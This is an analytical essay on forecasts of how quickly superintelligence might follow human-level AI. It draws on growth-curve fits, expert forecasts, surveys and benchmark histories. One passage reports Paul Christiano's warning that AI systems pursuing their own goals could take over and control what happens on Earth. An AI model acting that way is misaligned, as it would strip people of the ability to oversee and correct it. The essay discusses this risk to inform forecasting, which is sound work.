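A more basic objection is that people list recent events more densely than old ones. Suppose someone is asked to name important events and picks one from a million years ago, one from 100,000, one from 10,000 and so on, down to ten years ago. The intervals between them are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000 and so on. Each interval is 90% of the age of the event that begins it, so the points form a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

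The line doesn't show whether important events became more frequent. The person could have drawn up the same list if events had come at a steady rate but older ones were less well remembered or recorded. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, similarly argued in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone who drew the chart in an earlier century would also have seen events speeding up towards their own time.

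Kurzweil partly answered this objection by drawing a second chart from fifteen lists that other people had made, including Sagan's and one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He found much the same trend, which shows that he didn't pick the milestones to suit his theory. But the lists' compilers all lived in the same era, so if they all remembered the recent past in more detail, using fifteen lists wouldn't remove the bias.

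The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this doubt about his own version. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he counted back in 80-year human lifetimes from about 2040, which he called Omega. He placed farming 128 lifetimes before Omega, writing 64 and the Greek invention of democracy 32. The intervals keep halving, with the Enlightenment four lifetimes before Omega and the personal computer and the web half a lifetime before, around 2000. Because the intervals halve, infinitely many of them fit before 2040. In a later version he started at the Big Bang and divided by four each time, and also got a neat series.

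Schmidhuber wondered whether the pattern was only a by-product of how people remember. Individuals and history books might give about the same amount of space to the last ten years as to the hundred before them and the thousand before those. He suggested that this could explain why there have always been prophets who think the end is near. I think his doubt is more convincing than his series, because someone can halve an interval repeatedly and usually find an important event near each resulting date.

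### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's model

Estimates of world output avoid some of this problem, because nobody has to decide which events were important. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson found that two million years of such estimates fitted three periods of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and the growth rate rose roughly a hundredfold from one period to the next.

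Hanson's curve never reaches infinity, because growth within each mode is exponential. He got a rough date by assuming that the industrial mode would also end after output had grown a few hundredfold. This "weakly" suggested to him that a new mode might begin within the next century, with the economy doubling in days instead of years. His caution seems right, since the data contain only two changes of mode.

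David Roodman, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, treated the same long history as a single process in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His technical paper fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, more output supports more people and more inventions, which in turn raise output. The model is stochastic, meaning that it includes random shocks such as plagues and wars, so it gives a range of possible futures, each with a probability, whereas von Foerster's formula gave a single line.

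The model fits most of the past well, but growth in recent decades has been more stable than it predicts. Starting from 2019 output, it predicts that an explosion to infinite output is almost certain, with a median date of 2047.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls infinite output implausible and says that the model no longer predicts it once it includes natural resources that the economy can use up. Growth can then explode and later collapse. He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy tends towards instability in the long run, and he thinks a wide range of futures is plausible.

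The old figures are another weakness, because nobody measured output for most of history. Economists estimate it largely from population and from guesses about how close people lived to subsistence, so Hanson's and Roodman's data are less independent of von Foerster's population data than they look. Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the premodern figures are too unreliable to support a smooth hyperbola. Growth might instead have been slow for millennia and then sped up once, with the Industrial Revolution.

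### What the fits can say about AI

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains how growth could speed up for 10,000 years and then stop speeding up. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. For most of history, more output led to more people, who had more ideas. Then birth rates fell as countries became richer (the demographic transition), so rising output no longer led to more people as it had before. The 1960 forecast failed for the same reason.

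*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, makes a similar point. New ideas become harder to find, so even steady growth needs ever more people looking for them. One can consistently expect growth to stay flat while population responds weakly to output, and to accelerate again if the old feedback returned.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in an essay carried by the SSC Podcast (2019) that AI could bring the acceleration back. If money can buy machines that do research, a richer world can have more researchers without population growth.

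This is a good argument that AI could make growth explode. It also means that the fits can't forecast when AI will be able to do so, and a forecaster has to get that date from elsewhere. Roodman's data don't cover chips, algorithms or test results. His model reaches 2047 by assuming that the old feedback still works, although it has been weak for over a century. If AI restores the feedback in 2030, growth could take off well before 2047, and if AI never does, the date has no basis.

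I think the fits justify one modest conclusion, that today's growth rate may not be permanent. Growth of a few percent a year is recent, and earlier changes in the growth rate were very large. This is a reason to give some weight to a drastic change this century, but not to prefer 2035 to 2065 as its date.

These curves are even less useful for estimating the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, because measuring it requires two dates and each curve gives at most one, the date at which it ends. Ann and Ben, the two forecasters in the first section, could both accept 2047 as the year of superintelligence and keep their gaps of six months and ten years, and the curve would fit both forecasts equally well.

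We also can't infer the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence from the shape of a hyperbola. On the simplest one, growth reaches 10% a year ten years before the curve goes to infinity and 100% a year one year before. Those nine years would be evidence about the gap only if we knew how capable AI had to be to produce each growth rate, and we can't learn that from world output since 10,000 BC.

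Hanson's 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, comes closest to an answer. It notes that each earlier jump in the growth rate took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The economy now doubles in about fifteen years, so a third jump of the same kind would take less time than that. But the pattern rests on two cases, farming and industry, and it describes how quickly an economy changes after a new way of producing things appears. Both spread only as fast as people could migrate, build and trade, and neither required a machine to learn to design a better one.

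## How long the gap is said to be

Historical curves can't show how long the gap will be, so every estimate rests on somebody's judgement about AI itself. Such judgements date back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The best-known later ones come from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026.

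Only four of the nine entries below include a length for the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Most of the writers gave a date for very powerful AI but no starting point to measure from, so their dates don't show that they agree superintelligence will follow quickly.

| Who and when | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine probably before the end of the twentieth century | None |
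| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | None |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | 16 years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No single date | Three classes, from minutes to centuries |
| OpenAI, 2023 | AI beyond expert level in most domains, conceivably by 2033 | None |
| Altman, 2024 | Superintelligence possibly in "a few thousand days" | None |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI by 2027, superintelligence by 2030 | Perhaps a year, at most about three |
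| Amodei, 2024 | "Powerful AI" possibly as early as 2026 | None |
| Christiano, 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Possibly six months or less |

### Dates without a gap

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine could design even better ones and start an "intelligence explosion". In his account, the explosion begins after superintelligence exists. The claim discussed here is about the earlier step, from a machine as good as an ordinary researcher to one that far surpasses everybody, and Good gives no estimate of how long that step would take.

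Vinge told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He also wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after it arrived. Like Good, he was counting from the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so his remark does not forecast a short gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and two other OpenAI leaders called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The ten years start in 2023, so the gap this forecast allows depends on when human-level AI research arrives. The gap could be up to eight years if it had arrived in 2025, but at most one year if it arrives in 2032.

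Altman's view of the gap has changed. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, he expected a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. Less than two months later, he told Reddit users that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier. By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity had arrived, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). He did not give a number of months or years in any of these statements.

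Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar announcement to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He introduces the speech in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) by saying it is evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". This claim is harder to check than a date, because people who agree that the singularity has begun can still disagree about whether it will take one year or forty.

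Amodei's figures are the easiest to mistake for an estimate of the gap. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and thought it could come as early as 2026. He suggested that it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years start once powerful AI exists, and they are an estimate of how quickly it would produce cures, not how quickly it would become more intelligent. He also rejected the idea that such AI would transform the world within days, because experiments, hardware and institutions all take time.

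The next three forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive, and all three could be right whether the gap is a week or several years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has since given a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years and thought it might come within a few (*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi, 2026). NDTV reported in October 2026 that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put superintelligence a year to eighteen months away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

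Some uses of the word "superintelligence" leave no gap. In another post on thezvi, Mowshowitz gave a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 and counted AI that can fully automate AI research as an example. Used that way, the word describes AI that arrives just when the gap is supposed to start. He also expects such AI to lead "quickly" to AI that can do everything better than people, but he doesn't say how quickly.

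### Four estimates of the length

Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap runs from 2029, when he expects a machine to pass for human in conversation, to 2045, when he expects the singularity. He treats passing for human as human-level intelligence. But his billionfold threshold for 2045 is far beyond what most people mean by superintelligence, which would arrive well before that year on his own curve. The sixteen-year figure therefore depends on an end point that hardly anyone else uses.

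Bostrom's three classes of takeoff differ in how much time people would have to react. In a slow takeoff, governments could try out policies, train experts and correct mistakes. In a moderate one, people would have some time to respond, but mostly with plans and institutions that they already had. In a fast one, hardly anyone would have time to deliberate, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations. He measured takeoff from roughly the ability of one ordinary adult to a system far more capable than all of present-day humanity working together. That span is longer than the one from human-level AI research to superintelligence, so the same course of events would take longer on his measure.

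Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is closer to the usual claim. He called it strikingly plausible that by 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He expected the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. These dates allow a gap of up to three years, although his best-known sentence suggests one year.

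Christiano made the most specific recent estimate in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he argued that fully automating AI research might start a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed this would result in superintelligence. He called the evidence on the feedback loop very uncertain, and thought full automation could be several months to several years away.

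Aschenbrenner and Christiano both start with an amount of progress and then say how fast AI researchers would make it. If going from human-level AI research to superintelligence would take D years at the old pace, and the AI researchers make progress s times as fast on average, the gap is D/s years. Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in one year requires a speed-up of ten, and Christiano's roughly nine years in six months requires about eighteen.

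| Progress needed, at the old pace (D) | Speed-up (s) | Gap (D/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 6 months |
| 10 years | 10 | 1 year |
| 10 years | 2 | 5 years |
| 30 years | 10 | 3 years |

Nobody knows D. Progress in algorithms measures how efficiently a company can train and run AI, and nobody has shown how much more efficiency would produce AI far better than people at everything. A natural guess is that ten more years like the last ten would be enough, since the last ten took AI from clumsy translation to research mathematics. We also don't know s, because it has to describe the period after AI takes over the research.

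### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano returned to the subject in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which began on November 9. His main claim was about a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, quote his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. He said he had no quantitative model for this and that any number would be a subjective opinion.

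In the second lecture, he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours, on which AI systems had gone from completing under 2% acceptably to around 40% in a year. He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October than the whole previous decade had. He then asked, "what if the same thing happened in machine learning?", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

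The same lecture included a longer forecast. Judging by progress since 2018, he thought that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He saw no evidence that progress would slow before then. This forecast seems to need only continued progress, not an intelligence explosion, so it would allow a gap of several years.

The most widely spread number comes from his interview a week later, *We could be 12 months away from AIs* (Patel, 2026), in which he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if developers do not slow down. This is a forecast about a date, so it combines the chance that AI automates the research soon with the chance that superintelligence follows soon after. People who disagree about the gap can therefore give the same forecast. Someone would get one third from a 50% chance of early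 automation and a two-thirds chance of a very short gap after it, or from a two-thirds chance of early automation and a 50% chance of a very short gap.

Christiano had been much more cautious about dates. In *Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel notes that in 2023 he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a structure around the Sun to capture its energy, and a 40% chance by 2040, though this is a very demanding milestone. He now says his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress, according to thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His views have recently changed a lot because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and because METR and Anthropic reported that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

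In an earlier essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought this was more likely than a fast takeoff. But a takeoff could be slow in this sense even if AI went from human-level research to superintelligence in a few months, because the definition only fixes the order of two economic events.

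### What the surveys asked

Surveys are better evidence than essays of what researchers in general think, since most people who write essays on superintelligence have strong views about it. In several surveys, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point and give the chance of something much better within two years and within thirty years after that. The table gives the median answers.

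| Survey | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of 4,271 (17%) | 10% | 60% |

Müller and Bostrom's overall result depends heavily on who replied. The largest group, 72 people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, gave a median 15% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. Only 29 of the 100 most cited AI researchers replied, and their median was 5%. In his 2014 book, Bostrom warned about the small samples, the selection of respondents and the unreliability of subjective opinions. He drew only a weak conclusion, that superintelligence might perhaps follow human-level AI fairly soon.

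AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace and colleagues' surveys, wrote to researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, so its sample represents the field better. It changed both the starting point and the end point of the question. The starting point was now Grace and colleagues' higher bar, machines that beat human workers at every task. The median chance given to a further leap within two years was only 10%, even though machines that meet this bar are already superintelligent by some definitions.

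The question's end point was a machine "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine that writes contracts no better than a good lawyer, but for a thousandth of the price, might count. The chance of superintelligence in the usual sense, machines vastly more *capable* than people, should therefore be somewhat lower than the 60% given for thirty years.

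A gap of "a few years" falls between the two intervals in the question. If the leap has a steady 10% chance of happening in each two-year period until it occurs, the chance that it has happened is about 23% after five years and 79% after thirty. Müller and Bostrom's 75% is close to the thirty-year figure, and AI Impacts' figures are lower. If the steady rate is even roughly right, the typical respondent thought a gap of under five years was possible but unlikely. However, all three surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many researchers have changed their minds about AI since.

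Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, to which 15% of those invited replied, included a question about an argument for a short gap. In this argument, AI does nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. A majority of respondents gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. This need not conflict with the 10% in the table, which comes from a question about a shorter period, two years, and a different event, machines becoming vastly better than people at every job.

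The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when AGI will arrive, rather than how long the gap to superintelligence will be. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). In the institute's June 2026 results, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

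The panel's results are also easy to misread. The institute first presented one of them as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panellists what share of the panel would later pick "rapid" as the best description. A panellist could be certain that 23% would pick it and still put the chance of rapid progress close to zero. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the mistake.

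The forecasting website Metaculus has asked its users how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. That is the gap the claim is about, but nobody can score the answers until both events have happened.

### The record of past forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which the forecaster was writing.

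Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Newspapers and magazines repeated this for years. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that a spreadsheet error had produced the close match, so the finding is weaker evidence against experts than it first seemed. The cluster around twenty years is a separate result.

Another suspicion is that people predict what they hope to live to see. In 2007 Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, the dates given in favourable predictions tend to fall just before the forecaster can expect to die. Maes had collected predictions that people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and had noticed that the dates tended to fall late in the predictors' lives.

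Armstrong and Sotala tested this law on predictions of human-level AI by comparing each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law held, the dates would cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths. They were spread widely on both sides, so the law failed. Individual cases can still seem to fit it. Good, born in 1916, would have turned 84 in 2000, and Kurzweil, born in 1948, will turn 97 in 2045. The larger collection is more trustworthy because it is easy to find a pattern in two forecasters.

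Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

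He included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

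The largest miss came from the newest AI Impacts survey, which polled over 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate it. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

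### Why success on benchmarks doesn't carry over

It is reasonable to give more weight to predicted arrival dates from people who were right about the last two years. Those who expected fast progress on mathematics and programming had a better picture of how AI was developing than those who didn't, so they deserve more attention when they say that human-level AI research is close.

The forecasts Todd scored all came due while people were still running AI research, with growing help from AI, so their success is much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. The length of the gap depends on how fast research goes once people are no longer needed, and on how much is left to do. Someone could predict every benchmark score up to that point and still be wrong about both. The 1960 population formula gave good totals for three decades, then failed because families' behaviour stopped matching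 its assumptions.

The successful forecasts are also not independent of each other. When AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue all turn out too low. Twenty such forecasts are therefore closer to one test of a person's general optimism than to twenty separate tests. Someone who always predicts fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast, whether or not they understand the reason.

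No one can correct an estimate of the gap the way Todd corrects company leaders' predictions, because there is no earlier gap to compare it with. Todd got his rule of six to eighteen months by comparing the leaders' past predictions with what happened. Applying the same rule to Christiano's estimate of six months would give a gap of up to a year and a half, but the right correction might be a factor of three, a factor of thirty or none at all.

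*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, finds the same problem even with forecasts of when AGI will arrive. None of those forecasts has been resolved, so the field can't use them to measure how reliable its forecasters are. The report adds that people with similar training, working at the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

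In a November 2026 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil gave different forecasts, though both had seen the year's benchmark results. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Another year of benchmark scores could show which of them has the better sense of how soon AI will be able to do AI research, but not how long superintelligence would take after that, unless AI took over the research during the year.

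## Whether machines would pass quickly through the human level

Many forecasts of a short gap rely on AI that does AI research. Another argument is that the gap would be short even if people kept doing all the research, because human abilities, from the least intelligent person's to the most intelligent's, cover only a narrow band of possible intelligence. AI that improves steadily would soon pass through that band. In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared AI to a train that might not "pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". Evolution seems to show that small changes can have large effects, since modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that builds nuclear reactors. Software also has advantages over any brain, because its owners can run it faster and copy it.

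### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky drew the best-known picture of the narrow band of human intelligence in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He says that in everyday life people imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He instead draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, and extends it far to the right. He argues that the idiot and Einstein belong close together because they have the same brain parts, with at most minor genetic differences.

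When Yudkowsky showed this line at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he was used to putting planet-sized computers there. He admits that he got the idea of such computers from science fiction, which is not evidence.

His line mixes up three kinds of distance: how much two brains differ in design, how much they differ in performance, and how much engineering work it would take to get from one to the other. Only the engineering work affects how long AI will take. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people's performance varies a great deal even though their brains are so alike. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics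 contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

The similarity of human brains also doesn't show that engineering greater intelligence would be easy. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so people would differ in intelligence even if improving a healthy brain were extremely hard. Likewise, removing a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean adding one would improve it. AI Impacts concludes that differences between people are very weak evidence about the pace of AI, whichever side cites them.

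Some of the variation comes from practice. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a thousand years ago the median person couldn't write or do arithmetic. The range is probably narrower among people with equal training than among everyone, which partly supports Yudkowsky's view.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts also looked up when machines first performed as well as a human beginner and when they first matched or passed the best humans.

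| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | 1996 | 2016 | 20 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable. In StarCraft, DeepMind's program beat a strong professional in 2018, which Korzekwa (2020) takes as evidence that it played at a high professional level, but not that it was better than every human player. The first program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, was already just below expert level, so programs for this task never crossed the whole human range. Johnson (2018),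 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, estimates the crossing time at about ten years, although the program that matched eye doctors came twenty years after the first one.

Chess has the best records of machine progress. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program already played like a beginner, with a rating of about 800, although the source of that figure is unclear. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any rating a human has achieved, and by 2020 the best program had 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year within the human range and about 47 a year beyond it. Progress didn't slow once programs passed the best humans, but crossing the human range took 49 years because the range is very wide. On the standard rating formula, a beginner would score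 about one point in 160,000 games against the best human.

In classifying photographs, by contrast, researchers needed more than 14 years to build a program as good as an untrained person, then only three to match a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that the median of five untrained people classified 81% of the images correctly, and the better of two trained annotators about 95%. Everyone's brain is good at recognizing objects, so training adds little. People have to learn chess, and they end up at very different levels. They also have to learn AI research, so its range of human ability is probably closer to that of chess.

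The speed of progress also depends on how quickly developers can buy more computing power. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares old and new versions of the chess program Stockfish and attributes 30–50% of the progress in computer chess to faster hardware. For decades, chess programmers had to wait for computers to improve, but a company that can buy ten times as many chips next year doesn't have to wait as long.

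Some crossings of the human range took only months because they covered just the top of it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that programs took over thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman level. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a low-ranking professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. In 2017 a later version started from random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee. By then its developers knew how to train such a program, which had taken the field decades to work out.

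The top of the range is also the part that matters for the gap, because the gap starts when AI matches human researchers, not beginners. Chess programs crossed even that part slowly. At 43 rating points a year, they would need about 16 years to get from around 2200, the level of a weak professional, to Rybka's level.

Recent language models are crossing the human range faster. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places models and people on one scale, using mostly scientific and technical tests. Models passed the average person in late 2022 and specialists in 2025, and the lab forecasts that they will pass the very best performers in October 2027, about five years after they passed the average person. The human data are sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups, and one reader disputed that models have passed the average person,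 who still has a job. If research ability followed the same path, getting from a typical specialist to the best in the world would take about two years, and superintelligence lies some way beyond that. This gives some support to a gap of a few years, even without self-improvement, but not to a gap of a few weeks.

### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago, and animals have had brains for over 500 million years. The last step to the human brain therefore took little more than 1% of that time. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet humans have been to the Moon and are shrinking the forests where chimpanzees live. If AI developers are about to take a similar step, its effects could be enormous and sudden.

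The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are not especially good at solving problems on their own but are very good at copying each other, so useful tricks build up over generations. He gives the example of the explorers Burke and Wills, who starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian outback where the Yandruwandha people lived without trouble. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha but hadn't learned to prepare it properly, and it harmed them.

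*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better when they had to learn a solution by watching someone else.

Robin Hanson took a similar view in his debate with Yudkowsky, stressing that humans could share and accumulate innovations. If he and Henrich are right, the leap came mainly from a growing store of knowledge, and it happened once. Language models learn from that store during training, so AI has already had much of the benefit.

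Yudkowsky replies that a brain must be able to absorb culture before culture can help it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to use a spoon but never learned to speak. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky also points out that our ancestors' brains kept growing for a very long time, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Natural selection would have stopped favoring bigger brains if the extra intelligence had brought ever smaller benefits. Henrich can also explain this growth, because a bigger brain is more useful when there is more to learn from others. Both explanations fit the fossils, and culture and brains probably spurred each other's growth.

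In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano made a different objection that applies whoever is right about culture. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for making tools or doing science, so their ancestors could stay close to a very useful ability for millions of years without acquiring it. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and sell weak versions of them as soon as they can. A small change is therefore less likely to turn a useless system into a brilliant one, because somebody will probably have built the mediocre system in between.

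The pace of evolution is also a poor guide to the pace of AI development. Animals could see and grasp things hundreds of millions of years before anyone could do algebra, but computers could do algebra first, and robots still have trouble handling laundry. If AI doesn't acquire abilities in the order that evolution did, the short time between apes and humans can't show how long machines will take to make the last step to human level.

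### A hundred thousand copies

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* explains that Bostrom distinguishes several ways of being superintelligent. A mind can be better than others, as Einstein's was better than most. Many good minds can work together, or one mind can think so fast that it develops general relativity within an hour. Software only as good as a person could become superintelligent in the last two ways as soon as somebody has enough chips to run it.

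Suppose a company has an AI as good as a competent human researcher. It runs 100,000 copies, and each does in a day what the human would do in thirty working days. The company then gets 3 million researcher-days of work every day. Thirty times human speed is generous by current standards, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes today's AI agents as "typically several times faster than humans". At five times human speed, the company would get 500,000 researcher-days of work a day.

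But these researcher-days would produce less research than those of 3 million good human researchers, partly because research involves waiting. If a human spends 60% of a project thinking and writing code and 40% waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that thinks thirty times faster cuts the 60% to 2% and leaves the 40% unchanged. The project takes 42% as long, so it is about 2.4 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 2.5 times faster.

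A copy could start other projects while it waits, but all the copies need chips for their experiments. A company with 500,000 chips to spare for experiments could give each of 100,000 copies five chips. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. His examples are ageing and nuclear fusion, where scientists need years of experiments in the physical world. His point applies less strongly to AI research, because much of it happens on computers, where experiments are quicker.

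Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If 1,000 different people each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will almost certainly solve it. If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance but all succeed or fail together, the chance stays near 1% however many copies the company adds. Developers can vary the instructions that each copy gets, so the real chance is somewhere between these two, but nobody knows where in that range it falls.

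In other ways the copies are better than people. The company can copy its best AI researcher instead of hiring an average one, and it can give every copy what it teaches one. It could also move 100,000 copies from one problem to another within a day, which hardly any human institute could do with its staff. On work that divides easily into parts, such as checking a huge amount of code, AI of only human quality would far outdo any human team from the start. But on a problem that needs one unusually good idea, 100,000 competent copies might do no better than a diverse group of a few dozen people.

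### If intelligence is not one scale

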